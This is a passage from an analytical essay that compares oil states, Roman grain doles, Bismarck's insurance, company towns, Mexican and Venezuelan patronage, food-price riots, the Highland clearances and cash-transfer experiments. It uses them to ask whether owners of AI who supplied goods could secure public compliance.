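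Kuwait comes closer than any other oil state to a direct test of whether free goods keep people quiet. In January 2011 its emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and more than a year of free basic foods. In November, protesters angry about corruption stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. The gifts did not keep the country calm for even a year. They may still have limited what people asked for, since the protesters wanted a new prime minister rather than the end of the monarchy.

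Kuwaitis had an unusual advantage in the parliament they had elected since 1963, which could question ministers and force them out. This conflicts with the simplest version of rentier theory, in which people who pay no income tax don't get a say. But emirs suspended the parliament in 1976, in 1986, and again in May 2024, the last time for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept receiving subsidies and public salaries after losing their main way to bargain over them.

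Gulf rulers thus give their citizens a great deal but little say in government. This is good evidence that provision and concentrated power can coexist for decades, as the fourth link of the chain requires. It is also evidence against the view that a ruler who doesn't need people's work or taxes will normally fail to provide for them.

The well-paid public jobs, cheap housing and free healthcare go mostly to citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work outside government, often for poor wages. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a foreign worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Some governments have loosened these rules, but a worker who goes on strike still risks deportation.

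Doing work that the economy needs is therefore not enough to secure a share of the oil money. A Gulf employer needs builders, but he can replace any builder with another from abroad, so none of them has much bargaining power. Citizens do better, although the economy needs their work less, because the ruler has to live among them, recruits his soldiers and officials from them and can't easily deport them. If the owners of AI provided goods on the same basis, most of the world's population would be in the position of the foreign workers, except that they would not have the jobs.

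Citizenship is not a perfect protection either. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has avoided nearly all of these problems. The state saves the money in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. A 3% return would be $9,000 a year for each person. The government spends part of the return through the ordinary budget, which parliament controls, rather than sending people cheques.

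Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. Wider evidence suggests this mattered. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with a weighted average of countries that had similar histories but no oil shock. Oil made most of the 12 less democratic in the long run, but not those that were already highly democratic.

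A newer example is Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, think the threats to its democracy come from ethnic division and winner-take-all elections, and that oil has not transformed its politics. But oil may take many years to damage a democracy.

This is encouraging for the rich democracies where most AI firms are based, but Norwegians still pay high taxes on their own earnings, so their government has never been able to do without them. Norway isn't a rentier state if that means a state that lives mainly on resource income. It shows that a democracy can handle a very large windfall well while its people still work. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the moment when governments get as much of their revenue from AI companies as Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Norway is a reason to doubt that warning sign, since a government can reach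 that level and still serve its people very well.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. It abolished its income tax in 1980. Many Alaskans therefore receive money from their state government and pay it no tax on their wages, much as in the Gulf, but they can still vote out the people who run it. Elections are easier to preserve in Alaska than in an independent country, because federal courts and the US constitution also protect them.

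Alaska's politicians can cut the dividend. After oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for it in 2016, leaving each person $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund's savings but does not entitle anyone to the dividend, so politicians have to approve it every year. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the legislature approved only part of the money. Still, Alaskans could challenge the cut in court and at an election, which Kuwaitis can't do while their parliament is suspended.

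### Where the comparison fails

Oil states differ from an automated economy in several ways, and most of the differences make the oil cases look too reassuring.

Oil rulers still need people to guard the palace and run the ministries. Much of what Gulf citizens receive comes as public salaries, which pay for some work and buy some loyalty. Even a small workforce can threaten a ruler by striking. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on the armed forces, but in late 1978 striking oil workers cut production by well over half, and his government fell within months. If AI replaced people throughout the economy, the army and the civil service, as Drago and Laine expect, rulers would no longer need citizens' work and would lose this reason to provide for them. Workers would also lose the power to threaten rulers by striking.

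Oil states also depend on workers in other countries, who earn the money that pays for the oil and make most of the food, cars and medicines that the rulers hand out. When oil prices collapse, rulers have less to give, and some ration it politically, as Venezuela did with its food boxes. Owners of automated farms and factories would not need foreign customers or suppliers, so they could provide goods more cheaply and reliably, and a slump elsewhere would do little to weaken them. Until automation reached that point, though, AI firms would still sell mainly to businesses whose customers live on wages, so they would have more to lose from mass poverty than an oil exporter has.

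Small oil states have reason to fear their neighbours and need protectors. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out. While in exile, the emir promised to restore the parliament he had suspended in 1986, and Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. A country with the world's best AI might need no protector. It could still fear a rival with AI nearly as good, but Drago and Laine think this rivalry would make things worse for the public, because a state that taxed its AI firms to pay a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. The earlier cost estimates suggest that this is a better argument against generous payments than against basic ones.

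Finally, oil runs out. Saudi Arabia's plans for life after oil depend on private businesses and a larger workforce, and Drago and Laine point out that the country has begun to reform its treatment of women at the same time. Income from AI need not decline, so the owners of AI might never face the loss of revenue that many oil states experienced before becoming more democratic.

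## Rulers and employers who supplied food and goods

Rulers of oil states can be generous without asking for much, because their money comes from abroad. Most others who have supplied food and goods on a large scale wanted something in return, usually votes, work or public order, and they often got less of it than they hoped.

### Rome's free grain

In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let citizens in Rome buy a monthly ration of grain from the state at a low fixed price. Publius Clodius, who also courted poorer voters, made the ration free in 58 BC. The monthly ration was about 33 kilograms of wheat, more than one man needed but too little for a family. Any adult male citizen living in the city could claim it, rich or poor, but slaves and foreigners could not.

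Julius Caesar gained control of Rome's grain supply by winning a civil war. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, he counted the residents street by street, with help from their landlords, and cut the number of people receiving free grain from 320,000 to 150,000. The cut doesn't seem to have caused a revolt, though Caesar also sent tens of thousands of citizens to colonies overseas, which must have made it easier. The number later rose to a little more than 200,000, according to *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, Augustus's own account of his reign. Augustus also made three cash gifts of 400 sesterces a head, each to at least 250,000 people.

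Recipients did not have to do anything in return for their grain, and most still worked to meet their other needs. Augustus planned to hand out tickets for four months' supply at a time so that people would lose fewer working days. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Augustus*, they urgently asked him to go back to monthly shares, and he agreed.

The poet Juvenal complained in the early second century that a people who had once handed out military commands now wanted only bread and circuses, meaning chariot races. On this view, the emperors had bought off the public so that it lost interest in politics. The French historian Paul Veyne disputed this in *Bread and Circuses* (1976), a history of patronage by notables, senators and emperors (Elster 1993, *A Historian and the Irrational*). Veyne thought the theory wrongly assumes that ordinary people would involve themselves in politics if nobody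 distracted them. In his view, most people leave government to others as long as it is bearable, so the emperors had no need to buy them off. He thought emperors gave because giving displayed their superiority over everyone else, and because Romans believed a good emperor should give.

The dates support Veyne. Politicians introduced the grain largely to win citizens' votes, which still counted then. Citizens lost their real say in elections more than a century later, in AD 14, when Tiberius moved the choice of magistrates to the Senate. The races didn't keep people out of politics either, since the circus was one of the few places where thousands could shout at the emperor together. During a food shortage in AD 190, a crowd from the circus marched on the villa of the emperor Commodus and demanded the death of his chief minister, Cleander, whom Commodus then had killed.

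The grain probably helped keep Rome quiet, but it also led people to blame the emperor when supplies ran short. Emperors had more to fear from their soldiers than from civilians. After the palace guard put Claudius on the throne in AD 41, he promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, more than 37 times one of Augustus's gifts to a civilian.

### Bismarck's insurance

German workers in the 1880s could vote, so their response to provision is easier to measure. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, wanted to stop them from supporting the socialists. A law of 1878 had banned most socialist organisations and newspapers, although socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals. Bismarck then introduced health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. He hoped the policy would "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed" (quoted in Kersting,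 *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, 2025).

The health insurance paid for industrial workers' doctors and medicine, and gave sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers paid the rest, so Bismarck's government did not fund the benefits. The insurance did improve workers' lives, and research that Kersting cites found that it helped them live longer.

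It did not make them vote for his allies. The socialists' share of the national vote, as recorded in German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview*, fell under the ban and rose once the insurance laws began to pass:

| Election | Socialist share of the vote | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 9.1% | Before the ban |
| 1878 | 7.6% | Government campaigning for a ban |
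| 1881 | 6.1% | Ban in force |
| 1884 | 9.7% | Health and accident insurance passed |
| 1887 | 10.1% | Health insurance in operation |
| 1890 | 19.7% | Pensions passed |

The party won about 312,000 votes in 1881 and 1.4 million in 1890, more than any other party. German industry was growing, so the party might have gained these votes even if the insurance hadn't helped it. Kersting tests whether the insurance helped by using differences in earlier coverage. Local and company schemes already insured about 35% of industrial workers before the new law. The law changed little for textile workers, about 60% of whom were already covered, but a great deal for construction and timber workers, only 18% of whom were.

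Kersting compared Prussian constituencies where many workers gained insurance with those where few did, allowing for the number of industrial workers in each. The socialist vote rose more where more workers gained insurance. A typical difference in new coverage between constituencies (one standard deviation) was enough to explain about 80% of the party's average gain between the elections just before and after the reform. Both kinds of constituency had followed similar trends before the law, which makes the comparison more credible. But the insurance began in December 1884, after that year's election, so its early effect must have come from what voters expected and whom they credited.

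Many workers seem to have credited the socialists for the insurance. Bismarck told parliament that even the modest reforms made so far would not exist if so many people weren't afraid of social democracy, and the socialist party quoted him in its campaigns. The party also became more moderate, which let it claim the issue of social reform. Kersting found no sign that the insurance helped the party by raising wages or drawing workers to particular places, or that the party's gains came from strongholds of its radical wing. Workers had learned that pressure produced benefits, and they could vote for more pressure without losing their sick pay.

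Some historians still count the policy as a success for Bismarck's state, because the socialists became less revolutionary. The socialists had voted against all three insurance laws, but by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008). The monarchy survived until it lost a war in 1918. The insurance may have helped secure compliance in the sense of preventing revolt, but it did not keep the people in charge from being challenged. The growth of the socialist vote was one of the main reasons Bismarck lost power in 1890.

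### Company towns and the ability to leave

An employer who owns a worker's house and the nearest shop controls much more than the worker's wage. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers south of Chicago in the 1880s. It had brick houses, gas, running water, a library and a theatre, and by 1893 about 12,000 people lived there. The company owned the whole town and could end a lease at ten days' notice. The economist Richard Ely, who stayed there, called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism" in an 1885 article.

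Pullman expected sober, loyal workers and a profit on the rents. After a depression began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. A federal commission later found its rents were 20–25% higher than those for similar housing nearby. Workers did not have to live in the town, but many believed the company favored its tenants when work was short. In the year to July 1894, the company's wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million, while its dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million.

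The workers struck in May 1894. The American Railway Union then refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and the stoppage spread across much of the country. Pullman's houses and library had not made his workers loyal, and his owning them had given the workers a second grievance against him. But a federal court banned the union's leaders from supporting the boycott, President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago, and the strike collapsed in July. The company took people back only if they promised not to join the union. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered it to sell the parts of the town it didn't need for manufacturing.

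Coal companies had a worse reputation than Pullman. In the early 1920s, almost 80% of miners in West Virginia lived in company towns, compared with about 9% in Illinois and Indiana. At many mines, the company also ran the local store and advanced pay in scrip, private money that the store accepted. According to the usual account, companies charged whatever they liked at these stores and kept miners too deep in debt to leave.

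The economic historian Price Fishback examined this story in a 1986 article and a later book, *Soft Coal, Hard Choices*, and found it mostly wrong. Prices at company stores were usually close to those at independent stores in the same area, though some isolated stores charged more. Many miners took a substantial part of their pay in cash, which they could not have done if the store had kept them permanently in debt. Miners had little choice of shops within a town, but they often moved to jobs elsewhere. Hundreds of mines competed for them, so a company with an expensive store had to offer higher wages or lose its workers.

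Being able to leave protected individual miners, but it gave much less protection to miners who wanted to stay and change the terms as a group. A miner's lease usually ended with his job, so a company could respond to a strike by evicting miners and their families. When private detectives carried out evictions at Matewan, West Virginia, in 1920, a gunfight broke out and ten people died. The following year, thousands of armed miners fought the county sheriff's forces at Blair Mountain until federal troops arrived.

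Leaving also helped only when other employers were hiring. Pullman's workers lived beside one of the largest labour markets in the country, but few jobs were available there in the winter of 1893. Hayek conceded this exception for times of acute unemployment.

### Food and money as conditions of loyalty in Mexico

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000, often stopped supplies to people who opposed it, which neither Bismarck nor the Roman emperors did. The PRI held regular elections throughout, and Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* argues that it used them partly to identify supporters and opponents. The party could then send government money to places that had voted for it and withhold money from places that had not.

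*Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2008) uses the threat of lost funding to explain why Mexicans voted for the PRI despite disliking it. A Hoover Institution article sets out the argument. Local governments received about 80% of their money from higher levels of government, which the PRI controlled, so a town that elected an opposition mayor risked losing most of that money.

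Suppose a town raises 20 by itself and receives 80 from outside, and local PRI officials waste or steal 40% of the total. The town gets services worth 60. An honest opposition mayor without the outside money could provide only 20, so even voters who would otherwise much prefer him choose the PRI. The party could waste up to 80% of the budget before the town would get better services under the opposition. If most towns had voted for the opposition together, the PRI would have lost the national government and with it the power to punish any of them, but voters in each town didn't want to be the first to switch.

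In the same example, a town that could raise more than 120 by itself would do better without the PRI. Something like this happened in the 1980s and 1990s, when a debt crisis left the party with less to give and trade with the United States gave some towns more money of their own. The places that defected first had higher incomes, faster growth and more foreign trade. Once some had defected, others found it safer to follow. The opposition won about 8% of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly 50% in 1997, and it won the presidency in 2000.

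The PRI also used fraud and repression. Magaloni agrees that it committed fraud in the 1988 presidential election, but thinks fraud played a minor part in most of its earlier national victories, which were by huge margins. The PRI's opponents often had no candidate in rural areas. The threat to withhold money was therefore probably important, but the opposition was also weak, and people knew the party could do worse than withhold money.

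Late in its rule, the party used such money through Pronasol, an anti-poverty programme that ran from 1989 to 1994. The programme cost an average of 1.18% of national output a year and paid for benefits to individuals and for local projects such as roads and water supplies. *The Political Logic of Poverty Relief*, by Diaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni, finds that the party diverted the money from its stated purpose to serve its electoral needs. Officials who later tried to audit the programme found that some of the projects in its accounts had never existed. In January 1994, near the end of the programme, an armed rebellion broke out in Chiapas, one of the poorest states.

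Magaloni (2006) acknowledges in *The Politics of Vote Buying* that scholars disagree about how much such spending helped the PRI survive. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues conclude that benefits that officials could grant or withdraw at will won significantly more votes than benefits that followed fixed rules, but did less to reduce poverty. Cash, building materials and cheap loans work better than roads for winning votes this way, because a government can't easily stop one household from using a road.

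In 1997 Mexico's government introduced Progresa, later called Oportunidades, which paid poor mothers if their children stayed in school and the family visited a clinic. Officials chose families by measures of poverty. When Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues interviewed recipients in 48 poor communities in Oaxaca in 2009, all of them said their benefits were safe however they voted. One woman recalled that people used to have to be "with the PRI" to get anything.

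### Venezuela's food boxes

Venezuela's government tied food to politics during an economic collapse in which many people could not afford enough to eat. The opposition won control of parliament in December 2015. In April 2016 President Nicolás Maduro's government began distributing boxes of rice, pasta, flour, oil and other basics, almost free, through local committees in which ruling-party activists played a large part. By 2018 the government said the boxes reached about six million households, which would be most of the country.

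In 2017 Venezuela's government also introduced the Fatherland Card, an identity card with a code that officials could scan. People used it to receive bonuses and other benefits. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that the Chinese company ZTE had helped build the card's database, which could hold a person's income, medical history, party membership and whether they had voted. Before that year's presidential election, Maduro talked of a prize for cardholders who voted. On election day, his party set up stands near polling stations where people could have their cards scanned.

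The card could record that someone had voted, but there is no good evidence that it recorded who they voted for. People who depended on the boxes may not have wanted to risk finding out whether it did. Even so, official turnout was only 46%, partly because most of the opposition boycotted the election.

The presidential election of July 2024 is a better test, because the main opposition took part. The electoral authority declared that Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published the detailed results. The opposition collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed its candidate winning about 67% of the vote. After eight years of food boxes, most voters apparently voted against Maduro. The security forces put down the protests that followed and arrested about 2,000 people.

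Even so, the boxes may have kept hungry people who voted against Maduro in secret from protesting in public, where a local committee member might see them. More than seven million Venezuelans have left the country. In the coalfields, departures forced employers to offer better terms, but Maduro's government relied mainly on oil revenue and did not need most of the emigrants' work. Their departure left it with fewer people to feed and removed many likely opponents.

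### Giving as a form of coercion

Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018), in *Coercive Distribution*, offer a general theory of cases like these. They argue that dictators often hand out land, food or jobs without waiting for a threat of revolt, in order to undercut rival elites and make ordinary people dependent. They see this giving as one of the most effective kinds of coercion rather than a substitute for it. Most other accounts treat a dictator's gifts as given in exchange for support or in response to a threat of revolt, as in the revolution constraint.

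Peru's military government used redistribution to attack its rivals. Between 1968 and 1980 it took about 15,000 properties, with 45% of the country's agricultural land, and gave them to rural workers. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* describes how this destroyed the landowning elite. Weakening that elite gave the generals a reason to redistribute land even without a peasant revolt, and they gave up little of their own because the land belonged to others. Redistribution didn't keep them in office for long, however, and they returned power to civilians in 1980.

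Mexico's land reform better illustrates dependence. The government gave peasants land as communal property and tightly restricted what they could do with it. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, by Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2016), finds that the government handed out more land in election years, based on data from Mexican states between 1917 and 1992. The restrictions left peasants dependent on the regime for their survival. Albertus (2021) argues that authoritarian governments usually withhold secure property rights when they redistribute land because they would rather control rural people than see them prosper independently. The exceptions, Albertus argues, are governments that face foreign pressure or a threat to their existence.

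Under the theory, owners of AI would have a reason to provide goods even if they didn't need workers or fear a revolt. They might feed people to stop them from relying on a rival or on an elected government. But that reason would last only while there was a rival to weaken. The theory also can't explain every case, because the Mexican government later set up Progresa, which made people less dependent on the ruling party.

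### When governments raised the price of food

If goods help to secure compliance, taking them away should weaken it. In January 1977 the Egyptian government, under pressure from its foreign lenders, announced cuts to subsidies on refined flour, rice, sugar, cooking gas and other goods. Crowds rioted the next day from Alexandria to Aswan. About 80 people died, police arrested more than a thousand, and the army came onto the streets. President Anwar Sadat restored the subsidies within two days. By several accounts, army commanders had been unwilling to act against the crowds unless he did.

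Later Egyptian governments reduced the bread subsidy more slowly, by letting loaves shrink and raising the price in small steps during the 1980s. In 2024 the government quadrupled the price of a subsidised loaf, from 5 to 20 piastres, without riots on the scale of 1977. By then inflation had made 5 piastres almost worthless, and the authorities had become much harsher towards protest. An uprising had removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 even though his government kept bread cheap. The protesters' best-known slogan was "bread, freedom, social justice".

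Poland's communist government tried to raise food prices four times in twelve years. In December 1970 it announced increases two weeks before Christmas, and workers in the Baltic ports went on strike. Soldiers and police killed about 45 people, but the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, lost his job, and his successor cancelled the increases after textile workers in Łódź struck the following February. In June 1976 the government announced much larger increases and withdrew them after a day of strikes and riots. Higher meat prices in July 1980 set off the strikes that led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members.

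The fourth attempt to raise food prices succeeded. General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law in December 1981, imprisoned thousands of Solidarity's members and put troops on the streets. In February 1982 his government more than doubled food prices on average. Some people protested, but there was no national strike. The same workers had defeated smaller increases when they were organised and the government was less prepared to use force. Cheap food had therefore helped to keep the peace, but a government willing to use enough force could do without it, at least for a few years.

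In all these cases the recipients believed the government owed them low prices. When a government has promised cheap food, people feel little gratitude for receiving it but great anger if it stops. This anger gives recipients some protection against sudden cuts, but less against gradual ones, because there may be no single day when everybody has the same reason to protest.

### Landlords who no longer wanted their tenants

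The Scottish Highlands are the closest historical case to the worst AI scenario, in which owners find a more profitable use for their property than supporting people. Smith described landlords who fed followers because they wanted soldiers. After the rebellion of 1745, the British government ended the chiefs' private courts and armies, and landlords increasingly wanted rent. From the later eighteenth century, sheep farmers from the south offered far more rent than small tenants could pay.

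On the Sutherland estate, managers moved roughly 6,000 to 10,000 people out of the inland valleys between about 1807 and 1821. The managers offered most of them small plots on the coast and expected them to take up fishing and other work there. Some left only when the estate's men pulled down or burned their houses. In 1816 a court tried Patrick Sellar, one of the managers, over deaths during an eviction in Strathnaver, and acquitted him.

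In the west and the islands, many landlords at first wanted to keep their tenants because they made large profits from kelp, seaweed that workers burned to produce chemicals for making glass and soap. These landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive, officially to protect passengers. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper foreign products ruined the kelp trade, and landlords who had tried to keep their tenants began to pay for their passage abroad. This fits Domar's theory well, since the landlords interfered with tenants' freedom to leave only while labour was scarce.

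The potato crop failed in 1846, as it had in Ireland the year before. Charities, the government and many landlords supplied food, often in return for work, and far fewer people starved than in Ireland. But the crisis lasted about ten years, and landlords became less willing to pay. Some also feared that parliament would make them legally responsible for supporting healthy people without work, and such a duty can give an owner a reason to remove people. Landlords evicted many tenants and helped more than 10,000 people to emigrate, some of whom had little choice.

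Historians disagree about how much of this was greed. John Prebble, in his popular history of 1963, argues that chiefs betrayed people who trusted them. James Hunter also blames the landlords, and stresses what the crofters (small tenants) lost and how they fought back. Eric Richards emphasises a growing population on poor land, falling prices and landlords' debts, and doubts that most estates could have supported everyone for long. The Sutherland family spent large sums from its English fortune on roads, harbours and villages for the people it had moved, although much of this failed. T. M. Devine has shown that many landlords gave substantial relief early in the famine, and that Lowland landowners had also removed a great many people, with much less public attention.

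These accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about the result. Even landlords who meant well decided where their tenants would live and what work they would do, and the tenants had no legal right to refuse. In 1792 people in Ross-shire tried to drive the sheep out of the county, but soldiers stopped them. Similar protests followed for decades, but most were small and failed.

The law changed when crofters gained political power. In the early 1880s they refused to pay rent and fought police on Skye. Many won the vote in 1884, and they elected several of their own candidates the next year. In 1886 parliament gave crofters security of tenure and let a commission set fair rents, but this didn't help the people who had already left.

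### Alternatives, force and need

The cases differ in whether people could manage without the supplier, how much force the supplier had, and whether the supplier needed those people for anything.

| Case | Recipients' alternatives | Force in reserve | Givers' need for recipients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome under the emperors | Paid work | Large | Small | Mostly quiet, with riots over shortages |
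| Germany, 1880s | Wages, and benefits fixed by law | Large | Workers, soldiers and votes | More votes for the opposition, no revolt |
| Coal towns and Pullman | Other employers, in good years | Company guards and federal troops | Workers | Competitive terms in coal, but defeated strikes |
| Mexico under the PRI | Few in poor towns, more in trading ones | Moderate | Votes | Decades of support, then defections |
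| Venezuela | Emigration | Large | Small | Lost votes, suppressed protest |
| Poland | Few | Uncertain until 1981 | Workers | Price rises reversed, then enforced |
| Highlands | Emigration | Moderate | Small after kelp failed | Removal, with scattered resistance |

Being able to leave helped people only when those supplying them wanted them to stay. It kept company store prices down in the coalfields but did not help Venezuelans or Highlanders, whose departure suited the people in charge. Having their own income helped people more, as it did in the Mexican towns that could afford to lose the PRI's money. An income that AI owners cannot cut off is therefore more useful to the public than a choice of which owners to depend on.

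Force mattered most when goods failed to secure compliance. Pullman, Maduro and Jaruzelski all kept control after provision had lost its effect or ended, because soldiers or police obeyed orders. Sadat had reason to be less sure that his would obey. This is a problem for the fifth link of the chain, because none of these cases shows goods keeping a hostile population quiet for long without force behind them. Machines that always obeyed orders would remove the doubt that made Sadat give way.

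How givers treated people depended most clearly on whether they needed them, but some kept giving after the need had ended. The Highland landlords lost interest in keeping tenants once they no longer needed soldiers and kelp workers. Roman emperors, however, fed about 200,000 men long after they had stopped needing the men's votes, and their successors kept up some form of the dole for centuries. The Romans were also better placed to threaten their ruler, because they lived beside the palace and an angry crowd could reach the emperor before his army did. The Highlanders lived in remote valleys, and many of their landlords spent most of the year in Edinburgh or London.

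## What studies find when people are given money or goods

Modern welfare programmes sometimes pay some people but not others who are otherwise much the same. If the two groups then differ in their politics, the payments are the likely reason. Researchers have no such comparison group to show how Romans would have behaved without free grain.

### Support for the government in Uruguay

A left-wing coalition took office in Uruguay in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis. It soon began paying the poorest households about $70 a month, more than half the income applicants had reported. Most recipients also got a card they could use only to buy food. Nearly 10% of the country's households joined the programme, called PANES, which ran until the end of 2007.

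Officials gave each applicant household a score based on such things as schooling, overcrowding and whether it owned a refrigerator. Only households below a cutoff got the money. Households just either side of the cutoff are almost equally poor, so comparing them is nearly as good as a random experiment. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) makes this comparison with 1,942 households. Applicants could not have tailored their answers to the scoring formula, because researchers wrote it only after collecting the answers.

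About eighteen months into the programme, interviewers asked whether the current government was better than the previous one, the same or worse. Support for the current government was about 91% among households that had qualified and 77% among those that had narrowly missed. The gap was 11 to 14 percentage points depending on the statistical method, or 11 to 13 in the published version (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito 2011). Most of it came from people who would otherwise have seen no difference between the two governments. Few people who preferred the previous government changed their minds, and an unpopular ruler would most need to win over people like them.

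Early in 2008, three months after PANES ended, the gap was still 8 to 12 points. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that recipients had learned which party cared about people like them, though gratitude could also explain it. Households on both sides of the cutoff were equally likely to join a new cash programme, but at first only the former PANES recipients among them had food cards. Some of their lasting support may therefore have been for a benefit they were still receiving.

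Uruguay held no national election during these years, so the study measured opinions rather than votes. Recipients expressed more confidence in the president, and in other surveys, people who express such confidence are also more likely to say they will vote for his coalition.

### A disputed result in Mexico

Mexico's Progresa programme can be used to test whether receiving money affects people's actual votes. To evaluate it, officials chose 320 poor villages at random to join in September 1998 and made another 186 wait until January 2000. By the presidential election in July 2000, the first group had received money for 21 months and the second for six.

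De La O (2013), in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, compared 417 voting precincts. Turnout was 5.3 percentage points higher where villages had joined the cash transfer program early. Votes for the ruling PRI, as a share of all adults, were 3.7 points higher there, while the opposition's share hardly differed. De La O concluded that the money had brought PRI supporters to the polls without converting opponents. Threats to stop the payments seemed an unlikely explanation, because the party could have threatened villages whether they joined early or late.

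Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, found that De La O's data were wrong. De La O had used village names to match villages to precincts, but the census office and the electoral office often used different names for the same village, or the same name for different villages. One precinct in San Luis Potosí contained six villages with 97 people in total, but name-matching had added a town of more than 100,000. Because De La O divided votes by the number of adults, an error like this could make turnout look close to zero.

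When Imai and colleagues located the villages by their map coordinates, the population figures changed in 71% of De La O's precincts, and the effects on turnout and PRI support were no longer statistically significant. An earlier version of their paper reported that correcting just two observations removed the main results. Election and enrolment records for the whole programme also show no sizeable gain for the party in power in 2000 or 2012, and a loss in 2006.

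Imai and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mexican health insurance. They matched 148 areas into 74 pairs and randomly chose one area in each pair to get early access before the 2006 election. They again found no effect on support for the ruling party, by then the PAN, and concluded that voters do not reward a party for benefits that it cannot steer towards its supporters. But their estimates do not rule out a small reward. In one check on 129 groups of precincts, the estimated effect on the PAN's share was a loss of 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2, which is compatible with a gain of about 3 points.

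### Support for the opposition in Uganda

In 2008 the Ugandan government offered grants to groups of young people in the poor north who wanted to take up trades such as carpentry and tailoring. It had 535 eligible proposals and funded 265 of them, chosen at random. The average grant was $382 per person, about a year's income. Four years later, recipients earned 38% more than applicants who had not been funded.

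*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) found that recipients of an anti-poverty program in Uganda were no more likely than unsuccessful applicants to support the ruling party. In the 2017 working paper, 88% of unsuccessful applicants said they had voted to re-elect President Yoweri Museveni in 2011, and recipients were 4 percentage points less likely to say so. About 7% of recipients had joined or worked for the opposition, compared with about 4% of unsuccessful applicants.

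Blattman and colleagues suggest that an independent income freed people from needing the ruling party's favours. Recipients liked the party no less than other applicants did, but they were more willing to act against it. Their similar opinions of the party also make it less likely that recipients were just more honest with interviewers, since honesty should have changed their stated opinions too. But the researchers had not planned to test political outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely, and the published version describes the increase in opposition support as slight.

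If the explanation is right, Uganda is the best evidence here against the idea that generosity secures compliance. Museveni's government gave people something it could not easily take back, and they used it to become less dependent. A monthly food parcel from an AI owner would make its recipients more dependent.

### Whom people credit

Other experiments also disagree. *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution* (Galiani, Hajj and colleagues, 2016) found that small payments in Honduras before the 2001 election had no effect on the governing party's vote, while larger ones before the 2013 election increased it. *The local electoral impacts of conditional cash transfers* (Labonne, 2012) used a randomised programme in the Philippines and found that local incumbents gained 26 percentage points where politics was competitive. According to *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*,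 a 2021 review by Araújo found that such payments generally helped incumbents. Blattman and colleagues mention a concern that journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no effect, which would make the average effect look too large.

The results may differ partly because of whom people credit. During the Great Depression, the US government hired unemployed people directly through the WPA and subsidised jobs at private companies through the PWA. Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, found that the WPA won votes for the Democrats, who had created both programmes, while the PWA had no clear effect. If the government taxed AI owners and sent people the money, the owners might get as little credit as Bismarck got for his insurance.

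In a large American trial, non-profit organisations rather than the government provided the money. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. The larger payments barely changed how people voted, which party they preferred, how far they trusted institutions or whether they supported democracy. The estimates in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* are precise enough to rule out an effect on turnout as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer people. People who received the larger payments did like their state governor more, although governors had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch suggests this was because they were in a better mood.

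Some effects may take much longer than three years to appear. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* finds that unconditional payments to American households did not change how often parents voted, but children from the poorer families voted more when they grew up.

A basic income trial in Finland made recipients more likely to vote, contrary to the bread-and-circuses theory that people who receive an income lose interest in politics. The government chose 2,000 unemployed people at random and replaced their benefit with a basic income of the same size (*Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021, describes the design). Their turnout in municipal elections rose by about 3 percentage points, and by 6 to 8 points among people who vote only sometimes. The effect persisted in national elections after the trial.

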